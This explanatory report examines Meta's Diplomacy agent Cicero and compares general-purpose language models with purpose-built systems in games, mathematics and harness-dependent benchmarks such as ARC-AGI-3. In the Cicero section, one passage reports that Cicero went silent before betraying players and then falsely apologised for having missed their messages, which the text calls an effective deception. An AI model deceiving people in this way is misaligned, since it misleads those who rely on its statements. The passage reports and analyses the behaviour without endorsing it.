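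In one example, Cicero is playing France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will withdraw, and it starts moving its own armies away from the coast. If England replies angrily, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England asks Cicero to leave two of Cicero's regions in return, Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable according to its planner.

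### What Meta built for Diplomacy

The most general part of Cicero was its language model, R2C2, which had 2.7 billion parameters and was first trained on internet text. Meta then trained it further on messages from Diplomacy games.

Cicero's training data came from webDiplomacy.net, which supplied records of 125,261 games, 40,408 of which included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in total. Meta did not have to create this data because people had produced it while playing for fun, but a team working on another negotiation game would need a similar archive.

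The records didn't show which moves each message was about, and a player's final orders are a poor guide because players lie and change their minds. So Meta trained another network to predict what two players would do if their conversation stopped at a given message. To reduce the effect of lies, the team removed the 5% of turns most likely to lead to a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They also added invented messages in which both players confirmed their orders, so that the network would treat the latest proposal as agreed. On 194 hand-labelled test messages, the network's predictions included the right order 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

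The filters took the most detailed hand work. The team trained sixteen classifiers to detect nonsense, using human messages and deliberately corrupted copies of them. Some corruptions targeted particular weaknesses of the language model, such as miscounting armies or mishandling words like "can't". The team tuned and tested the classifiers on more than 3,000 messages that experts had labelled as sensible or not. Other filters removed messages that contradicted Cicero's intent or gave away its plans, and a list of about 100 banned words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", stopped it from inventing a personal life. During the league games, the nonsense classifiers alone rejected 53% of the messages the model wrote.

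Experts also wrote sample opening messages so the model could imitate their style. Another rule made Cicero try to message every player at the start of each turn for the first two game years, because strong players talk far more than average ones.

The planner is harder to classify because its core algorithm, piKL, is fairly general but took extra work to adapt to private conversations. Brown and colleagues report that piKL also predicts strong human play better than imitation alone in chess, Go and the cooperative card game Hanabi. For example, the extra work included making Cicero predict each opponent separately, because its prediction for France should not reflect a secret deal between Italy and Austria.

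### Forty games in an online league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy.net with five minutes of negotiation per turn. The site told its users that it took part in AI research, but Meta waited until the study was over to tell Cicero's 82 opponents that they had played against a program.

The games ended after eight game years. If nobody had won outright by then, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%, which Meta described as more than double the average human score. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so a player who averages 25.8% leaves the other six an average of 12.4%. Cicero's score was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

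Cicero ranked fourth of the 46 participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The player ranked first in the smaller group averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won a 21-player, eight-game tournament within the league. It was clearly much better than a typical league player, but these results don't show that it was better than the best players.

The five-minute turns probably helped Cicero. Meta ran its conversations with its six opponents on separate machines, so it could hold them all at once, while a person had to divide the five minutes among them. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also kept people from noticing its mistakes. According to the blog post *On the Diplomacy AI*, it is normal after a breakthrough like this for someone to find out why the particular version of the problem was easier than expected, and the short turns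 are a good candidate for the reason here.

### Removing parts

Meta measured how much the board information and the intents improved Cicero's messages. Two Diplomacy experts on the team rated messages from three versions of the model in 126 situations, without knowing which version wrote each one. All three versions had been trained on Diplomacy conversations, and the messages were unfiltered.

| Version | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably better than an average player's message |
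|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the board and past moves | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With intents as well | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Giving the model the board state did the most to make its messages fit the game, and intents mainly helped it stick to the plan. The test covered only 126 situations, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. About one in eight of the full version's messages still didn't fit the board, which explains why Meta needed the filters.

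The team also ran 280 simulated games for each pairing, in which one version of Cicero played against six identical opponents. The opponents were either copies of Cicero or "imitation agents", which copied human moves and messages without planning.

| Version | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Full Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
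| Without nonsense filters | 35.8% | Not tested |
| Without sending or reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Position values learned from human games only, without self-play | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Removing the intents and filters, which had taken so much work, did not weaken Cicero in these games. But the imitation agents it played against responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content. In human games, allies send each other many friendly messages, so the agents had learned to be friendly to anybody who wrote a lot. A setting that made Cicero send about four times as many messages raised its score against them from 32% to 50%. Brown and colleagues conclude that games against such agents may be an unreliable way to test changes in dialogue. The only fair test of the filters would be games against people with the filters switched off, but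 Meta did not report any such games.

Cicero's planning mattered more than its messages, at least against opponents that also planned well. Against copies of Cicero, a version without messages scored about 4 points lower, a version without self-play scored about 6 points lower, and a version that replaced the whole planner with imitation scored about 10 points lower.

### Talk and moves

Meta already had a strong player before it added language. Early Diplomacy programs, which date back to the 1980s, used hand-written reasoning and a fixed set of negotiating signals. In 2019, researchers trained a network to copy moves from about 150,000 human games, and it easily beat the best hand-written program at the version of the game without negotiation. Meta's Diplodocus then combined human-like play with planning and self-play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus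 each averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*).

One measure of what conversation added comes from Cicero's league games, where Meta compared the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given before any conversation that turn. Conversation raised from 2.1 to 2.6 the number of times per game that Cicero correctly supported another player's move or another player correctly supported Cicero's. Human players averaged 3.5 with each other. Conversation therefore helped, but Cicero still coordinated less well than people did.

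In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much messages help Cicero by running 180 games between seven copies of it, of which three could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. With the better of the first two, they gained about 0.2 supply centres more than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Copies playing France gained 2.8 centres more than those playing Russia. Cicero's planner largely discounts proposals that would hurt the player who receives them, so talk may matter less among copies of Cicero than among people.

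They then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Copies of Cicero in the same game may also have coordinated easily with each other. Still, averaged over the seven powers, Cicero finished with about 6.0 supply centres and people with about 3.3.

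These players entered their planned moves before each negotiation, so Wongkamjan and colleagues could count how often a suggestion changed a player's plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts. The players knew that some opponents were programs and became good at spotting them, so some may have discounted Cicero's suggestions. In the original league, players had not been warned, and no in-game message suggested that any of them had recognised Cicero as a program.

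Cicero did better than human players overall but persuaded others about half as often as they did, which suggests that its advantage came from its moves. Talk could still have been essential, because a player who never replies will struggle to find allies, and Cicero's planning would have been worth much less without them.

One of the filters also affected strategy in a way its designers may not have expected. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the system, recalls that when Cicero planned to betray someone, the language model wrote honest messages about the plan. The filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, probably because people in the training data said this after a silence.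 Many players forgave it. A hand-designed filter and a habit copied from people together produced an effective deception, although Meta had designed Cicero to be largely honest.

### Was the structure a stopgap?

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, took Cicero as evidence that developers should build structure into AI systems, not just make models bigger. They wrote in Communications of the ACM three days after Meta's announcement, stressing how much of Cicero people had designed in advance, including its separate modules and specially made training data. They thought it resembled the hand-built AI of earlier decades more than most deep learning systems do, and concluded that machine learning may be most valuable inside highly structured systems.

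Marcus and Davis also doubted that much of Cicero would transfer. They expected that a different map or slightly different rules would require Meta to retrain it almost from scratch, after people had played another 125,000 games. AlphaZero, by contrast, could learn to play on a larger Go board with little new human work. Marcus and Davis may be too pessimistic about the planner, which is useful in several games, but they are right about the message labels and most of the filters.

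These two arguments are in tension. If Cicero's structure is worth copying, some of it should be useful elsewhere, but the parts they admired most were the least likely to transfer. Their case is strongest for the general idea of a language model that writes messages to fit a plan made by a separate program.

Noam Brown, who co-led the project, said in a 2025 interview with Latent Space that he used to think a system needed an explicit model of the other players, as Cicero has. He now thinks that AI models develop this understanding on their own as they grow, and that general reasoning techniques are more worth pursuing than methods for particular games. He still credits Cicero's design with making it easy to control, since anyone could see which moves a message was meant to support. A commenter in the forum thread *Meta AI announces Cicero* doubted that the paper contained any new techniques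 and suggested that Diplomacy with talk was somewhat easier than people had assumed.

Cicero's hand-designed parts clearly helped the small language model that Meta built it around, but this is little evidence about whether a much larger model would need them. The filters for counting and negation look most like stopgaps, because they corrected errors that a better language model would make less often. The planner addressed a deeper problem, since a model that only imitates people can be talked into bad moves, but a model that reasons well might avoid that without a separate program. Researchers can now test this, because general-purpose models have played full Diplomacy with no training for the game, as in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025).

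## Can models that were not built for a task now match the systems that were?

Cicero's language model needed a planner, filters and a large archive of human games to play Diplomacy well. By 2026 researchers were testing general-purpose models on similar games with little or no preparation. These models now roughly match the purpose-built systems at trivia questions and beat them at olympiad mathematics. They still fall short in the newest published tests of chess and poker. There seems to be no test that fairly compares them with the landmark systems for Go, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy.

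### Chess

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested each model in 32 games against eight chess engines of different strengths. It rated the results on the scale of Lichess, a free chess site where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. With so few games, either rating could easily be off by 100 points, so it is uncertain which model is stronger. Both are clearly below grandmaster level, whereas Deep Blue, which was built for chess, beat the world champion. Gemini would be expected to score about 5% against the median grandmaster and about 18% against the median FIDE Master, a player two titles lower.

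The main text does not say whether the models received a list of legal moves, which would make the game considerably easier for a weak player. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) deliberately left the list out. Their models received the position and all earlier moves as text. After an illegal move, a model was told only that the move was invalid, and a fourth failure on the same turn lost the game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest of the 11 models, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while the weakest often needed more than ten. Only 10–20% of the weak models' retries came in the first half of the game, probably in part because they had memorised standard openings. Game Arena's ratings can't be compared with Deep Blue's strength, because they are relative to the weakest model, which is set at zero.

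Chess tests of this kind also measure whether a model writes its move correctly. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers were not in valid chess notation, compared with 0.07% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning.

General models have improved quickly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 beat the average Chess.com player, who is rated 611. Ratings from the two sites are not interchangeable, however. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote chess engines, warns that an Elo rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. Even so, different scales are unlikely to explain most of a gap of more than 1,400 points.

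Bhaskar and colleagues also built a model, Queen, which reached 2697. It joins a general language model with 3 billion parameters to a chess network from Leela, using new layers that pass the chess network's internal signals to the language model. The team first trained these layers on questions about positions, such as which piece stands on a square or which captures will be possible several moves later. They then ran seven rounds of a procedure modelled on AlphaZero's training. Queen analysed a position and the positions after three candidate moves, a second language model merged the analyses, and Queen trained on the merged versions that Stockfish did not judge to be worse.

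Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the chess network has a rating of 2987 on its own, and stresses that the language model rates only 514 without it. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team got the 514 rating by removing the chess network from an early version of Queen that was rated 1782. Removing the network still lowered the rating by about 1,270 points, and the reduced version lost all 32 of its games, so its true strength could be even lower.

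Hand-written chess knowledge also proved useful again. Queen's training began with move explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest general models. The team also tried generating the explanations from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation function, which Stockfish's developers had deleted three years earlier. The model trained on these was stronger at each of the four stages they compared, with a rating of 2497 against 2346 at the last.

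### Poker

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. The models received each hand as text and had no tools. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand after adjustment for luck. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 1,362 mbb per hand, about twice as much as a player who always folds would lose.

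GTO Wizard AI had earlier beaten Slumbot, the purpose-built program that won the last annual poker competition in 2018, by 194 ± 41 mbb. GPT-5.3 therefore did about as well against GTO Wizard AI as a specialist champion from eight years earlier. General models are harder to compare with the landmark programs. Four professionals lost to Libratus by 147 mbb per hand. If GTO Wizard AI is about as strong as Libratus, the best general models may be near professional level, but the two programs have never played each other.

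The benchmark probably overstates the models' skill, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. Provost and colleagues found that the models vary their play too little, which reveals their hands. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raised from the big blind only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold. It also misread its own cards about 2% of the time, mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse.

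Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tested how much expert help adds in *PokerSkill*. Experienced players on the team wrote a library of advice covering about 60 betting sequences, 23 classes of hand and 46 bet-size thresholds. Before each decision, a fixed program identifies the situation, adds only the relevant advice to the model's instructions and narrows the choice of actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss to GTO Wizard AI fell from 132 to 57 mbb per hand, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 204 to 80. GPT-5.5's result was clearly better than Slumbot's had been.

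Li and colleagues describe the method as training-free, but it took a lot of task-specific engineering, much like the work in Joel Benjamin's notebooks for Deep Blue. The same library worked with three models without changes, but another game, or even six-player poker, would need a new library.

Skill at one game is a poor guide to skill at another. Game Arena also ran 900,000 hands of poker between ten models, with instructions that professional players helped write. GPT-5.2 came first at poker and fourth at chess. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which led at chess, came eighth at poker and lost money because it folded far too often.

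### StarCraft, Diplomacy and quiz questions

Language models decide too slowly to play StarCraft in real time, so *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests them on writing programs that play it. Each model had one hour to write a bot for StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft II, starting with a skeleton program, the source code of three simple bots, a combat simulator and a map analyser. It could play practice games but not use the internet. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote bots that won 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots.

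This is a weak comparison with AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II against people after 44 days of training. The human-written bots also took far more than an hour's work, so the 7% doesn't show how well the models could do if they had a month.

The general models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* had some help, because the designers refined the text that describes the board. The models played against other language models, and nobody seems to have entered a general model in a league of human players, as Meta did with Cicero.

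Watson was the first of the landmark systems that a general model matched. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model correctly answered 71.2% of the trivia questions in the TriviaQA dataset, with no search engine and only some example questions in the prompt. Watson's accuracy on unseen *Jeopardy!* clues was 71.1%. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because TriviaQA's questions are worded more plainly and *Jeopardy!* contestants must also decide when to buzz. But PaLM, a larger Google model, reached 81% on TriviaQA two years later, and neither model required close to the 60 person-years of work on question answering that went into Watson.

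### The gaps in years

Two kinds of system can match a purpose-built one without being made for the task. One is a general method, such as AlphaZero, that developers train separately for each task. The other is a single general-purpose model.

| Task | Purpose-built result | General method, trained for the task | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997, Deep Blue | 2017, AlphaZero (gap of 20 years) | Not yet matched in published tests (over 29 years) |
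| Trivia questions | 2011, Watson | Empty | 2020, GPT-3, on easier questions (about 9 years) |
| Go | 2016, AlphaGo | 2017, AlphaZero (under 2 years) | Empty: no comparable test |
| Two-player poker | 2017, Libratus | 2020, ReBeL (3 years) | Not yet matched in published tests (over 9 years) |
| StarCraft II | 2019, AlphaStar | Empty | Empty: no comparable test |
| Dota 2 | 2019, OpenAI Five | Empty | Empty: no comparable test |
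| Diplomacy | 2022, Cicero | Empty | Empty: no test against people |
| Olympiad mathematics | 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (silver) | Empty | 2025, OpenAI and Google models (gold) (1 year) |

The empty cells mostly reflect a lack of interest. A company has little to gain from teaching a chatbot Dota 2, and a test against professionals is expensive. Researchers have often tested general models on chess, however. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* concedes that specialised engines "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". A general model that could run such an engine would also play superhuman chess, but only because of the engine.

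### Mathematics

Mathematics went from specialised to general systems within about a year. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, introduced in January 2024, paired a language model with a program that deduces consequences from a geometric diagram. When the program got stuck, the language model, which had trained on 100 million computer-generated examples, suggested a point or line to add to the diagram. The system solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems.

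AlphaProof, which followed in July, wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It used AlphaZero's algorithm to learn by trial and error on about a million problems that another model translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the olympiad problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

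In 2025, OpenAI and Google each used a general language model on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. Both models read the problems and wrote proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. IMO coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers.

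Google wrote that it had trained its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, with reinforcement learning on data about multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It said it had also given the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI's researchers said they had relied on general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at test time, not on narrow methods for the task. They did not publish the training data, so outsiders can't check how much olympiad mathematics it contained.

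Google's preparation was task-specific, but writing hints about olympiad problems takes far less work than building a geometry engine and translating each question into a formal language. Such hints are also closer to what human contestants get from their coaches. The change from 2024 is therefore real even if both companies prepared their models thoroughly.

#### FrontierMath Tier 4

In 2026, models moved from competition problems to research-level ones. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, and some can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 97.6% on a revised version of the set. According to systems-analysis.ru, the revised version has 43 problems, two of them public, so the score corresponds to 40 of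 the 41 private ones.

Nobody steers the model while it works on these problems. In the GPT-5 Pro test, Epoch AI used a simple prompt and let the model search the web and run code. The human contribution comes earlier, when a mathematician finds a problem with a definite answer and makes sure it can be solved.

According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI funded the benchmark and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Memorisation would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, although the difference could be chance. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the revised set. If Epoch AI also held back a substantial part of that set, Astra must have solved nearly all of the held-back problems, and access to solutions can't explain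 its score.

#### Open problems and the people who guide the models

The same model did much worse on problems that nobody had solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave each model $300 per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The small fixed budget partly explains the low score. OpenAI had already reported that Astra helped improve two results on the gaps between prime numbers, one of which showed that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from 240.

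The amount of human guidance varies a lot when models solve open problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which a program forms a conjecture, proves it and checks the proof with minimal intervention, and others in which a mathematician reaches a new proof strategy through long conversations with a chatbot. Google (2026) reports that a team of agents solved seven open problems using Gemini 3.7 Flash. Teamwork, the framework that organised the agents, was not specific to mathematics, and Google also used it for engineering problems.

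People also contribute by choosing the problems. The forum post *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* notes that people who suspect certain problems are solvable can give a model more attempts at them. DeepMind's earlier research system, Aletheia, had three agents that checked each other's work. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that only 6.5% of its answers to 700 open problems were useful, so somebody had to separate those from the rest. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, write that the model solved research problems under the direction of expert mathematicians and scientists. The Aletheia paper, Feng, Trinh and colleagues' *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), lists 28 authors, seven of them as mathematicians.

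Carlo Pagano, one of the seven, also guided DeepMind's newest work, two number theory papers posted on 2 December 2026. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which makes predictions about class groups. These groups measure how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, and a computer checked the main theorems.

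Pagano's research is on the statistics of class groups, so DeepMind had a specialist in the right subject, which makes it hard to say how much of the result depended on the agents. The natural test would be to run them again with no guide, or with a mathematician from another field, and see whether they still found the proof. Brundage considers a result more impressive if a non-expert could have got it from the system. By that standard, the olympiad and FrontierMath scores are clearer evidence of what the models can do alone, even though the December theorem matters far more to mathematicians.

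### Has the task-specific work moved into training?

A model that nobody adapted after training may still have had a lot of task-specific work put into it beforehand. As a small example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, mentions that the only chess games in GPT-4's training data were between players rated 1800 or higher. Somebody had therefore chosen which players' games to train on, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar's human games.

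Training data can matter more than network design. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates that GPT-3.5 Turbo played at a rating of about 1750, while a language model trained on chess data reached about 2630. Language models can therefore learn to play at grandmaster level, and general models play weakly partly because their makers have trained them on little chess.

Companies do much more of this for skills they can sell. They buy data from experts, who write worked solutions, grade a model's answers or draw up marking schemes. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. TechCrunch reported the same month that Mercor, one of the companies that recruit experts for this work, was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. At that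 rate, a year would come to about $550 million and 3,200 person-years, more than 50 times the work IBM had put into Watson by 2010.

They also buy practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program with tasks, such as building a budget, and a checker that rewards the model when the totals are right. Writing the checker is much like choosing the rewards for OpenAI Five, since a badly designed one can teach the wrong habit. In September 2025 TechCrunch cited a report in The Information that leaders at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributed the model's skill at office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments".

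Some people take this spending as a sign that the models generalise poorly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that companies would not need to build in skills one at a time, such as using a web browser, if their models were about to learn on the job as people do. A month earlier, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but probably has a worse career than a talented student who practises for 100.

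The company Mechanize gave the best-known reply in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). Before GPT-3, developers trained a language model further for each task. GPT-3 was trained on enough varied text to do many tasks from a few examples. Mechanize expects reinforcement learning to produce similarly general models once the training environments are varied enough, which it estimates would take about 10,000 years of task time. Mechanize sells such environments, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the GPT-3 precedent is real.

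The two sides predict different things about tasks that nobody trained for, and the evidence so far is mixed. McPheeters found a correlation of only 0.26 between nine models' StarCraft bot scores and a widely used index of general ability. Two models that ranked near the top of a popular programming benchmark came near the bottom at StarCraft. McPheeters suggests that companies may be tuning their models for the most popular tests. With nine models, though, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.8 would fit the data. On the other side, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are meant to be unfamiliar.

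Separating the two explanations would require knowing what the models were trained on. DeepMind listed the chess knowledge it gave AlphaZero, down to the rule for overlong games, but companies publish no such list for their general models. Tests can also become training material. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released Game Arena's software and complete game records, so any company could now train its next model on them to improve its chess or poker results.

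## How much can the software around a model add, and how hard should a tester try?

A company can prepare a model for a task during training, where outsiders can't see the work, or afterwards, in the harness that connects the finished model to the task. Harnesses are easier to study because researchers can swap them without retraining the model. Many researchers did this in 2026, and their results look contradictory. On a benchmark of unfamiliar games, changing the harness raised one model's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. On software repair, changing the harness usually made no more difference than rerunning the same test.

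### What a harness does

To let a language model play a small video game, a typical harness repeats these steps:

1. It reads the current state of the game and converts it into something the model can take in, such as a screenshot or a grid of numbers.
2. It builds a prompt from the instructions, the available moves, the new state and some record of earlier moves.
3. It sends the prompt to the model, which reasons and writes a reply.
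4. It acts on the reply. If the model has asked to run a program, the harness runs it and returns the output. If the model has chosen a move, the harness makes that move in the game.
5. It saves the result. When the record grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness deletes the oldest part or has the model summarise it.
6. It returns to step 1, unless the game is over or the budget has run out.

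A designer can do each of these in a way that suits any game or only one. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a harness near the general end of this range. A small controller sends prompts and starts and ends each game, but contains no logic for solving games. The model does all the reasoning, programming and choosing of moves itself, in an ordinary Linux environment with files, a command line and Python. Its files last for only one game.

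Pokémon is an example of how much help people can write for a single game. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* on a livestream run by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. Zhang's harness read facts about the player and the surroundings from the game's memory, so the model did not have to work them out from the screen, and it kept a text map of explored areas. The model could also call on two other copies of Gemini, each with its own instructions. One planned routes, and the other solved boulder-pushing puzzles using instructions that described how the boulders move. Much of this would need rewriting for another game, and the boulder instructions would be useless in most games.

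A year later, stronger models no longer needed such help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake from the same series, with a harness that showed it only the screen. According to Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, Anthropic reported the same of its model Fable 5. But people have written about these games for decades, so the models may have learned a lot about them in training.

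### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is designed to remove that advantage. Each game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and offers a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. In one game, small patterned tiles indicate which of their neighbours must match a reference colour, and clicking a tile changes its colour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% at launch.

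The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, the median among the people who completed that level. A model gets 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning or running programs. A model that can write code may therefore build a copy of the game and test its plans there without penalty, which the human testers could not do.

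The benchmark includes 25 public games, which anyone can play, and Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize keeps back and uses for its leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the public games are easier by design. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them, while its official score was 1.5%. Comparing scores across the two sets therefore mixes the effect of the harness with the difference in difficulty.

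### GPT-6 Astra's missing memory

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model on the same Semi-Private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the memory features the model's maker designed for it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
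|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |

The better harness, which contains nothing about any of the games, added 36 points at the highest effort and 80 at low effort, and it was cheaper every time.

OpenAI explained the mechanism using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and its own products keep that reasoning in the conversation, but the official harness discarded it after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages. When OpenAI turned on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning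 and one that summarises old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

These settings are general methods. OpenAI uses the same ones in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Switching them on for one more task takes almost no human work, so their application cost, in Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' terms, is close to zero. A large harness effect is therefore weak evidence of task-specific engineering, and judging how much a result contains requires looking at what the harness supplies.

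It is also debatable whether the Provider Adapter adds something to Astra or the Standard harness takes something away. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it and that a shared interface makes companies' results comparable. OpenAI thinks a test should match how people use its models. These are answers to different questions, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

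### From plain tools to specialised harnesses

Claude Opus 5 seems to show an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives it an official score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Three weeks after the model's release, the developer Jeremy Berman reported 96.2%. According to *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Berman gave the model Anthropic's Claude Code environment, one command for making moves and a log of the game so far. He wrote no code for the benchmark and did not tell the model to write any particular kind of program. The model wrote 269 programs, including code to interpret the grid in all 25 games, search procedures in 23 and working simulators of nine. The run cost $540.

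But Berman used the public games, while the official score almost certainly comes from the Semi-Private ones, as the scores for Sol and Astra do. Nobody can tell how much of the 66-point difference between the two scores came from the harness. The Decoder also cautions that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public, so it may have prepared the model for games of this kind.

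GPT-5.6 Sol allows a better comparison, because several teams tested it on the same 25 public games.

| Harness | What it supplies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's Standard harness | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Retained reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Berman's coding environment | Also files, a command line and a log of the game | 73.7% |
| Schema | Also a procedure for working out a game's rules | 95.4% |
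| Tycho | Also a full structured record of the game and a method for modelling it | 100% |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, say that Schema, from Impossible Research and university collaborators, makes a model work like a physicist. The model decides what the objects in the grid are, writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses the program to plan its moves. This would help with many games whose rules are hidden but regular, but not much with negotiation.

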